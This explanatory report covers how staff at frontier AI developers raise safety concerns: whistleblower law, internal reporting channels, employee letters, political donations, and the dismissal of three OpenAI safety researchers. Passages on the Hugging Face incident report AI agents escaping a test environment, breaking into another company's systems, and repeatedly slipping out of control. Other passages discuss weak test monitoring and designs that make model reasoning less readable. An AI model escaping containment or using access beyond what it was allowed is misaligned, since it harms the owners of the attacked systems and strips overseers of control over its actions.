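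In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but people can also report directly to a public authority. Since November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office has accepted reports about AI models, including anonymous reports, through an online tool.

The directive also protects some people who go to the press, and OpenAI's policy sets out this right in an appendix for EU staff. Staff may be protected if they reported first and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if they reasonably fear that a report to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This is the closest the law comes to the letter's fourth principle. An OpenAI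 engineer in Dublin may therefore have a right to speak to a newspaper, which the policy doesn't offer to her colleague in San Francisco. Google DeepMind's London staff can't rely on the directive because it doesn't apply in Britain, which has its own whistleblower law.

The United States has no federal equivalent for AI. Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its labour committee. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, the bill would protect current and former staff who report a violation of law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second category would cover dangers that no law yet forbids. Staff also couldn't sign these rights away in a contract, according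 to Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector*.

The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September, Senator Chuck Grassley, its main sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. If this Congress doesn't pass it before early January, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses.

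Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the California rules. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as risk transparency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If that ended California's duty to follow a published framework, an employee who reported a skipped test might no longer be able to cite a legal violation, as she can now. In November one of the bill's two authors outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

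### Who sits on the safety committees

If the first person to read a report passes it on, it usually goes to a committee or an executive. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises the leadership, which appointed the group's members and chair under the December 2023 framework. The Safety and Security Committee consists of directors and can delay a release, so it is better placed to hear a complaint about the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

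Anthropic gives much of this work to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Two of its co-founders have held the post, so an engineer's report may reach someone who has real authority and owns a large amount of company stock. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside reviewers of the company's risk reports and includes a section on selecting them.

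Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework relied on management bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Meta's framework from the same month left approval to a leadership team.

None of these frameworks from 2023 and 2025 provides for staff to elect a committee member. Newer or unpublished committee rules might, so an assessor should ask for the committee's charter and find out who appointed each member. American companies also have a legal reason to be cautious about elected members, because US labour law restricts staff bodies that the employer controls.

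Even if the executives could outvote an elected member, colleagues could take concerns to her without filing a report, and she would know whether concerns Compliance had passed on reached the agenda.

### Reporting a skipped test

Suppose a developer's framework says the final version of every model must pass a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Eight days before a launch, an engineer preparing for it finds a result for a three-week-old version but none for the final one. The company follows the same reporting rules as OpenAI.

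She asks her manager first. He says nobody repeated the test because the two versions are almost identical. He may be right, and the framework may even allow skipping the repeat test, but he doesn't know who decided to skip it. The report can stall at this first step. If she lets the matter drop, the company will have no record that anyone asked.

That evening she writes to the anonymous line and gives both version numbers, the date of the old result and the relevant sentence of the framework. The company can't trace the message, but only five people can open that test log, and her manager remembers their conversation. A staff representative with the right to see every release's test records could have asked the same question without exposing anyone.

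Compliance has to classify the engineer's report of a skipped test, which fits both of OpenAI's categories. The policy lists noncompliance with the safety framework as an example of a safety concern, but an intentional breach of a safety policy as misconduct. If Compliance classifies the report as misconduct, the engineer should get an acknowledgement within two business days, but the 30-day update may arrive three weeks after the launch. The policy sets no deadline for safety concerns.

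When Compliance needs an expert on a skipped cyberattack test, the person who knows most about it is probably the head of testing, who may have decided to skip it. OpenAI's policy mentions a check for conflicts of interest only for misconduct reports.

She wants to know whether the company broke its framework, but Compliance has to establish whether the right people decided with enough information, so even an honest review may not answer her question. If the Safety Advisory Group knew the final version had no test result and recommended the launch anyway, Compliance can close the matter as a business decision. The directors may first hear of it in a quarterly summary, weeks after the release.

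The most serious gap is that the policy does not delay the launch during the review. A developer could fix this with a short rule requiring that, if someone reports that a required test is missing, the release wait until somebody produces the result or runs the test. This rule would be hard to abuse, unlike one that let any objection stop a launch, because if the result exists, the test team can find it in an hour.

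If the engineer isn't satisfied, she can go to California's attorney general without telling the company. She should be more careful about telling an independent evaluator that is testing the same model, because the outside authorities in OpenAI's policy are all public bodies. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 after accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, and that the researchers dispute the accusation.

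If the channel had worked, an assessor could follow the case through a dated file. The file would show that the report came in on Monday evening. On Tuesday a reviewer from outside the test team asked for the missing result, nobody could produce it, and the launch went on hold. The team ran the test on Wednesday and Thursday, the model passed, and the release went ahead on schedule. The file would also contain the reply to the engineer, the notice to the board and, if she had given her name, a check six months later on her pay, performance rating and projects. The report was useful even though the model passed, because the company didn't know the result until somebody ran the test.

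A company can choose its best case file to show an assessor, so totals across all cases matter more. Transformer reports a call for developers to publish how often staff use their internal channels and how the cases end, which OpenAI had not committed to do as of December 2025. The most useful figures would be the number of reports, the median time to a first decision, how many reports led to a new test or a delayed release, and how many reporters were still at the company a year later. A small developer might have to combine several years of figures so that nobody could identify the reporters.

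Zero reports would be a bad sign at a company with thousands of staff. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employer's whistleblowing policy. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish these policies, so it isn't a neutral source, but any developer could check the claim by asking staff in a short anonymous survey where they would report a skipped test and whether they would expect to keep their jobs if they did.

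## Letters, petitions and staff groups

An engineer who expects Compliance to close her report because it concerns a business decision can ask her colleagues to sign a letter. The leadership has no duty to answer it, but the signatures show how many people share the objection. Staff can organise a letter in a few days without an election, a budget or the employer's permission.

### Organising a letter

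A small group usually drafts the letter. Short letters tend to attract more signatures, because each extra claim gives someone a reason not to sign. The group then approaches a few respected colleagues whose names will reassure others, before opening the letter to everyone. It can also promise to publish nothing until, say, 200 people have signed, so that the first signers aren't exposed if few others join.

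Organisers have to check that signatories work at the company, since one invented name lets management question all the others. An email from a work address proves employment, but the employer can read it. Emailing a photo of a staff badge from a personal address is safer, if someone outside the company checks the photo and then deletes it. At Google, an online form on a work account would also store the signatories' names on the employer's servers.

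People who fear reprisals can sign anonymously once the organisers have verified them. The public list should then show only their employer, because a job title and a city are enough to identify someone in a team of six. Keeping unreleased test results out of the text is also wise, because publishing them gives the company a reason to discipline people that is unrelated to their objection.

What a letter demands probably matters more than how many people sign it. A chief executive can agree to "take safety more seriously" and change nothing, but if the demand is to delay a launch until a second team has repeated the test for weapons risks, staff will know within days whether the executive kept the promise. The executive may also find it easier to agree if staff send the letter privately, with a date for a reply, before it reaches a newspaper.

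Organisers often neglect the follow-up. Collecting signatures does not put anyone in charge, so someone has to take on meeting management, deciding what to do if no reply comes, and checking a year later whether management has kept any concessions it made.

### Six campaigns

Google staff have run most of the known campaigns at AI developers. The table's shares for Google are based on the total headcount of its parent company, Alphabet, at the time, so they may understate support among the people who build AI. The figures for the February and April 2026 letters come from Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

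| Campaign | Signatories | Demand | Response | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, April 2018 | Over 4,000, about 5% of staff | Cancel a Pentagon contract and adopt a policy against building warfare technology | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out AI for weapons | Google dropped the rule in 2025 |
| Google's AI ethics council, April 2019 | About 2,500, roughly 2% of staff | Remove one member | Google dissolved the council | Google lost an outside advisory body |
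| Google DeepMind letter on military contracts, May 2024 | Nearly 200, about 5% of DeepMind | End military contracts and create an oversight body | No commitment | None visible |
| Joint letter on the Pentagon's demands to Anthropic, February 2026 | Nearly 1,000 at Google (about 0.5%) and over 100 at OpenAI | Refuse domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight | Both companies agreed to classified work | None visible |
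| Letter to Google's chief executive, April 2026 | Over 600, about 0.3% of staff | Refuse all classified work | Google signed the contract | The DeepMind union campaign took up similar demands |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 at launch, from several companies | US support for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | No binding commitment so far |

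In late March 2019, Google announced an ethics council of eight outside advisers. Staff petitioned for the removal of one of them, Kay Coles James, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. James was then president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the whole council, which the petition had not asked for.

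The February 2026 letter had no such effect. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows fully autonomous attacks, one of the two uses the signatories had opposed.

### Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven to identify people and vehicles in drone footage with software, and Google supplied some of the image-recognition technology. Many Google employees learned of this only in early 2018. In April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen people reportedly resigned.

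On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles. Under these principles, Google would not design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but would keep working with the military in other areas. The signatories had succeeded in ending the contract, but the new policy was narrower than the one they wanted.

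They were partly lucky. Press reports valued the initial contract at about $9 million, less than an hour of Alphabet's revenue, although leaked emails suggested that managers hoped for far more later. The contract had an end date, so Google could let it lapse without breaking an agreement. The government didn't punish Google for leaving.

The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work. Lovely writes that Maven later became the Pentagon's way of using Anthropic's models in classified settings. In early 2025 Google removed the part of its principles that ruled out applications likely to cause harm. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, denied that this was a compromise to keep pursuing artificial general intelligence and pointed to geopolitical uncertainty. The classified contract followed in April 2026.

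Google could easily reverse its policy because it had written the principles itself and needed nobody's consent to change them. Its workforce had also more than doubled since 2018, so most employees had never had a chance to sign the Maven letter. Even a firmer promise might not have lasted unless somebody was able and willing to enforce it. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to clauses keeping DeepMind's technology away from militaries and putting any artificial general intelligence under an independent ethics board, which met once, according to Lovely.

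For nearly seven years, Google employees who objected to a weapons project could cite a published company rule against it. It is less clear whether this made anyone outside the company safer, since Palantir did the work instead.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Shortly afterwards, on 28 July, staff at the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier". They worried that AI systems would soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

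The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later rather than a pause.

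A copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. By early August the total was 1,324, according to software developer Simon Willison's weblog. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post by thezvi that strongly supports it.

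Addressing the government made sense because it could require all the companies to slow down. Each company believes less cautious rivals would overtake it if it slowed down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Irish Times reports that the companies also fear antitrust trouble if they agree on a slowdown among themselves.

But this choice also meant the signatories asked nothing of their own employers. On 28 August, one month after the letter appeared, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The letter contained no promises, so this did not break any.

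Executive support also makes the signatures harder to interpret, as it did with the OpenAI letter of November 2023. Endorsement makes signing safer, and it probably brought in people who would never have signed a protest. Even so, almost a quarter of the first signatories stayed anonymous. Some may have worked for companies that hadn't endorsed the letter, and others may have wanted to avoid attention online.

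The executives, including Amodei, may well have been sincere. But a slowdown that binds everyone would set a leading company back much less than pausing alone, and calling for one requires almost no sacrifice. A company that cites the letter as staff participation should be able to name something it would have done differently if no employee had signed. There seems to be no public example so far.

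The letter may be more useful to staff later. If one of the companies lobbies against international checks on training runs, its employees can remind their leaders what they endorsed.

### Jacob Coxon and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them and were racing anyway.

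Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before Jacob Coxon did, but this time colleagues who were staying supported him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. The Irish Times reported that an Anthropic employee wrote in an internal chat that "Jacob took the group chat public".

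Workers at several companies then urged their executives to pause development. The same week, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. Staff pressure may have affected the timing. But Amodei had already signed the July letter, so Coxon's resignation alone can't explain his position. Altman's offer still depended on what other companies did.

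Some workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. A manager may not worry much about another letter from a researcher who has signed several and is still training models.

A lasting group could do more than another letter. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's resignation. It aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage there.

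The Irish Times names no other founder and gives no membership figure. The coalition began as an informal side project, and its announcement is its only recorded activity so far. Someone deciding whether to join it or treat it as representing staff would want to know how many current employees of each company belong to it, who funds it, and how members choose its leaders.

### OpenAI's policy positions and its president's donations

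The best-documented recent claims of staff influence concern OpenAI's politics. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future and paid half. The group is a super PAC, an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It says it supports federal AI rules and opposes policies that would stifle innovation. Its critics, including some OpenAI researchers, see it as a campaign against AI regulation.

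Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that staff questioned Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May 2026. Employees were also disappointed that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks OpenAI withdrew its support for that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI later supported a California bill on independent audits at the last minute.

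Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson said that staff debate was good, but that the company's positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology and how quickly capabilities were advancing. Sources close to the companies said executives now expect some regulation and want to shape it in their favour. The dates fit all these accounts. Drafts from the policy team could help distinguish between them if they showed whether the team was already planning to change its position before the May meeting.

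Staff complaints about Brockman's super PAC, Leading the Future, led OpenAI to publish *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) on 1 June. The company wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had any insight into its operations. Some employees were pleased, but Transformer found that Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC and that the head of an affiliated group had described OpenAI as one of his funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had provided money. Employees had no right to see records that might have settled the matter.

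The evidence is stronger for the donation itself. In late September Brockman wrote to staff that Leading the Future had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and his wife had no plans to give more at the time, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Lovely had access to internal messages about the dispute for *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). Staff warned in these messages that the donations were hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to a summary in Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026).

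In this case, an executive wrote that the effect on staff was a reason for not spending $25 million. The concession was still limited, because Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and had raised more than $140 million in total. The midterm elections were also only about five weeks away, which left little time to spend a new donation well. Progressive politicians had campaigned against the super PAC too, and Representative Greg Casar claimed some of the credit.

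### The Guardrails Alliance

Some OpenAI employees opposed Brockman's politics with their own money. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favour AI regulation, started in June 2026. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, founded it, and tech employees, labour unions and parents fund it, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026).

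The group said at its launch that it had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million for the election cycle. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that its official filing showed receipts of only $741,778 up to 30 June. Unpaid pledges might explain the difference. The group had nearly $400,000 left on 30 June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

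Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000, of which $200,000 came from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. The total is therefore better evidence of his commitment than of staff opinion. He said four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

Guardrails first spent $250,000 supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. He narrowly lost his primary, although groups favouring AI safety rules spent more than $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million opposing him. In October Guardrails announced another $1.2 million to oppose two Republican House candidates and one Democrat, all of whom Leading the Future had backed (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). A related group, Guardrails Action,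 warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

After the midterms, Guardrails sent every Democratic office in Congress a memo on AI and data centres, according to Holzman in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*. Ordinary political campaigning like this could eventually produce laws that bind every developer. But professional organisers run Guardrails, and nothing in its public description indicates that employees have a vote on what it does. The group doesn't represent staff to their employer and can't ask to see a test result.

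### Why some campaigns worked

The share of staff who signed explains little about whether a letter or petition succeeded. About 5 percent of Google's staff signed the Maven letter and about 5 percent of DeepMind's signed the 2024 letter, but only the Maven letter succeeded. A smaller share signed the ethics council petition, which succeeded within days.

The results fit better with how much Google stood to lose by giving in. In 2018 it gave up a small contract, and in 2019 it dropped an advisory council that had barely started. By April 2026 its executives had seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. At least six other companies also agreed to supply AI for classified work, so Google would have lost the business to competitors if it had refused.

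Timing helps when a company can easily change course, as Google could when the Maven contract was ending. But early letters don't always work. The 600 Google employees wrote before the company had agreed to the classified contract, and it went ahead anyway. Incidents can also help. After the Hugging Face breach, executives had to say something about control over their models, and staff already had a demand ready.

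Staff also need to be hard to replace. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. This concentrates influence in a few hundred people, leaving most of their colleagues with very little. Pichai may worry less about 600 signatures from across Google than about 60 from the team that trains Gemini. Organisers should therefore publish a breakdown by team wherever the teams are large enough to protect anonymous signatories. Lovely expects this leverage to shrink once AI systems can do the researchers' work.

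How much credit staff deserve depends on what executives would have done without them. Staff influence is fairly clear in the case of Maven, where managers had hoped the contract would grow until staff opposition turned them against it. Brockman's decision is also good evidence of staff influence, because he mentioned the effect on staff himself. The role of staff in OpenAI's change of position on state bills is much less certain. "Pacing the Frontier" is the weakest evidence, because its signatories asked for something that several of their leaders already wanted.

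Six campaigns are too few to establish any of these explanations. The sample also probably makes letters look more effective than they are, because an internal letter that management ignores may never reach a newspaper. Other letters may have worked without being reported, since an executive who gives way in private has little reason to announce it.

Staff can build on an executive's existing sympathy for a demand by asking for something more specific. Amodei had publicly asked for tools to slow AI down. Anthropic's employees could then have asked the company to let outside inspectors measure the computing power used in its next training run and publish the result. He could have agreed without waiting for the federal government to act, and a refusal would have shown employees how far his support went.

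## What staff lack without an independent union

Suppose Anthropic's leadership agreed to let outside inspectors measure its next training run. A year later, a new executive could cancel the inspections, and the employees who had asked for them might have left. A recognised independent union normally brings five things that would help here: a right to information, protection against unfair dismissal, a body that outlasts individual employees, enforceable promises, and a tested claim to speak for the staff. The lack of each has caused trouble for staff at frontier developers, though in several cases a union would probably have changed little.

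### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. The New York Times reported this exchange, and twenty House Democrats repeated it in a letter to Sam Altman, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The Democrats added that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter on 31 August.

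The two employees' colleagues had no right to see the warnings or to ask how many test runs anyone was watching. A recognised union in the United States can demand information that it needs to bargain or to pursue a complaint under its contract. But OpenAI could have answered that monitoring models isn't a working condition. It could also have claimed confidentiality, as the electricity company Detroit Edison did when a union wanted to see its aptitude tests. In 1979 the Supreme Court let the company withhold the questions.

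Even a state government has struggled to get information from OpenAI. California sued the company on 16 November over the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

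A union would therefore have needed an earlier agreement that gave its representatives access to monitoring records. The executives already knew about the problem, so even with that access, the representatives could only have made sure that many more people knew and kept asking about it.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak had led a paper with Wang and others on the value of reading a model's chain of thought, the notes in which it works through a problem. By summer 2026 they were worried about new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down.

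*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an internal OpenAI channel and helped write a similar proposal. He said that he discussed the second proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

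Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

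The three fired researchers describe different explanations for their dismissals, and they say OpenAI gave them nothing in writing about what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that he had supposedly talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

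OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

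On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information and wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on what contact with those experts was allowed, as thezvi reports.

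OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also cited "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not describe it. The company agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its spokeswoman said Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

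Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether confidential information left the company, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed three less outspoken employees for the same conduct. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. The vague oral explanations count against OpenAI, as does some of its history. In 2024 it dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, officially for leaking. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had shared a brainstorming memo with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts, and OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–2028.

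Some evidence also supports OpenAI's side. Model designs are valuable secrets, and Anthropic too tells its staff not to discuss them with METR, even though it gives METR's people access much like an employee's. The researchers feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to pull back from outside auditors. But later in October, the company said it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

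In a letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November. At the start of December, there appears to be no public lawsuit, labour-board charge or official finding about the dismissals. California's suit concerns the Hugging Face attack.

### Just cause and outside arbitration

American employers can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, provided the real reason isn't unlawful. Most union contracts replace this rule with a just-cause clause, which requires the employer to prove it had a good reason. Arbitrators commonly ask whether the employee knew the rule, whether the investigation was fair, what the evidence shows, whether others received the same treatment, and whether dismissal was too harsh given the offence and the person's record.

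If the union and the company can't settle the dispute, they choose an outside arbitrator together and usually share the fee. The arbitrator can order the company to take the employee back and pay lost wages, and courts rarely overturn the decision.

At OpenAI, the arbitrator would have asked whether the company had a written rule against using Signal with outside researchers, and whether it had enforced that rule before. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. If dozens of colleagues used them without being disciplined, dismissing two people for it would be hard to defend. Balesni could have shown his authorisation to speak to Greenblatt. In Wang's case, OpenAI would have had to say which part of the email incident it objected to.

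OpenAI would also have had to show the arbitrator its evidence for the further breach of trust, in a closed hearing if the evidence contained secrets. Arbitrators generally hold an employer to the reasons it gave when it dismissed someone, so a company with a just-cause clause has a strong incentive to write down its reasons before dismissing anyone.

A union might also have changed the meeting about the phones. American employees with a union can insist on having a representative at an interview they reasonably expect could lead to discipline. Since 2004 the federal labour board has denied this right to employees without a union. A representative could have asked what the investigators were looking for before anyone handed over a phone.

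It is much harder to say whether the three would still have their jobs. If OpenAI could prove that one of them had passed on a model design, an arbitrator would probably uphold that dismissal. If its only evidence was deleted messages and one mistaken click, a warning or reinstatement seems more likely. The ruling might take many months, and a researcher who won could return without her access to the most sensitive models. A newly recognised union also has no just-cause clause until it negotiates one.

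Many American companies put a different kind of arbitration into individual employment contracts. It moves legal claims out of court, but the employer still doesn't need a good reason to dismiss anyone. An assessor who hears that a developer "offers arbitration" should therefore read the clause.

A developer could provide most of this protection without a union by writing a just-cause requirement for dismissal and a jointly chosen arbitrator into its safety staff's contracts. Montana already requires good cause for most dismissals after a probationary period. British employees with enough service can challenge an unfair dismissal before a tribunal, although tribunals seldom order an employer to take someone back.

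### Non-disparagement clauses

Some developers have also tried to control what people say after they leave. A non-disparagement clause forbids current or former employees to criticise the company. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress from Massachusetts, described in a letter to Altman clauses that OpenAI had routinely used to bind departing employees for life. Anyone who broke the clause risked losing all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

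Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company later, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. When the exit terms became public in May, Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then released most former staff from the clause against criticising it.

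In August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley asked Sam Altman what OpenAI had changed in its agreements so that staff could report concerns to federal regulators without penalty, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). Former employees had no representative to check the new contracts for them.

Sofia Liguori made public a lifelong non-disparagement clause at Google DeepMind. British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a legally protected whistleblowing report. A clause governed by British law therefore can't stop a worker from reporting a crime to a regulator, but it may well keep a former researcher from publicly criticising a lawful release.

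A union would probably have made the most difference over OpenAI's exit terms, because shares are part of pay and unions ordinarily bargain over the terms on which people leave. A departing employee sees only one exit agreement and may have just a few days to sign it, while a union lawyer would see the same clause in all of them. OpenAI did give way without a union soon after the press reported the terms, but those who had already signed and kept quiet for years gained least.

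### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

In 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said when he resigned in May 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute". The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week. OpenAI closed the team and moved its work into other research groups.

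By then, eight people known for their safety concerns had recently left OpenAI. Transformer found that only three of the ten people credited on the company's Superalignment grants announcement five months earlier, excluding administrative and communications staff, still worked there. Those three could still ask what had happened to the promised computing power, but doing so was no longer anyone's job.

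A union would have had an office, a record of past promises and elected replacements for representatives who left. It could have asked for the computing figures every quarter. It probably couldn't have saved the team, since employers normally keep the right to reorganise research, and it couldn't have made Leike stay. A standing staff committee could have kept asking questions almost as well, but management could have abolished it.

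The same weakness showed in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang in one afternoon. One commenter quoted by thezvi considered them central to the July letter on slowing AI, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the attempt to agree on an industry standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI may have been entitled to dismiss them, but all three efforts lost key people as a result.

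### Two pledges that the companies withdrew

In 2018, after the Maven protests, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some surveillance. It deleted the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for leadership in AI and geopolitical uncertainty, and argued that democracies should lead AI development. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but they no longer rule out weapons.

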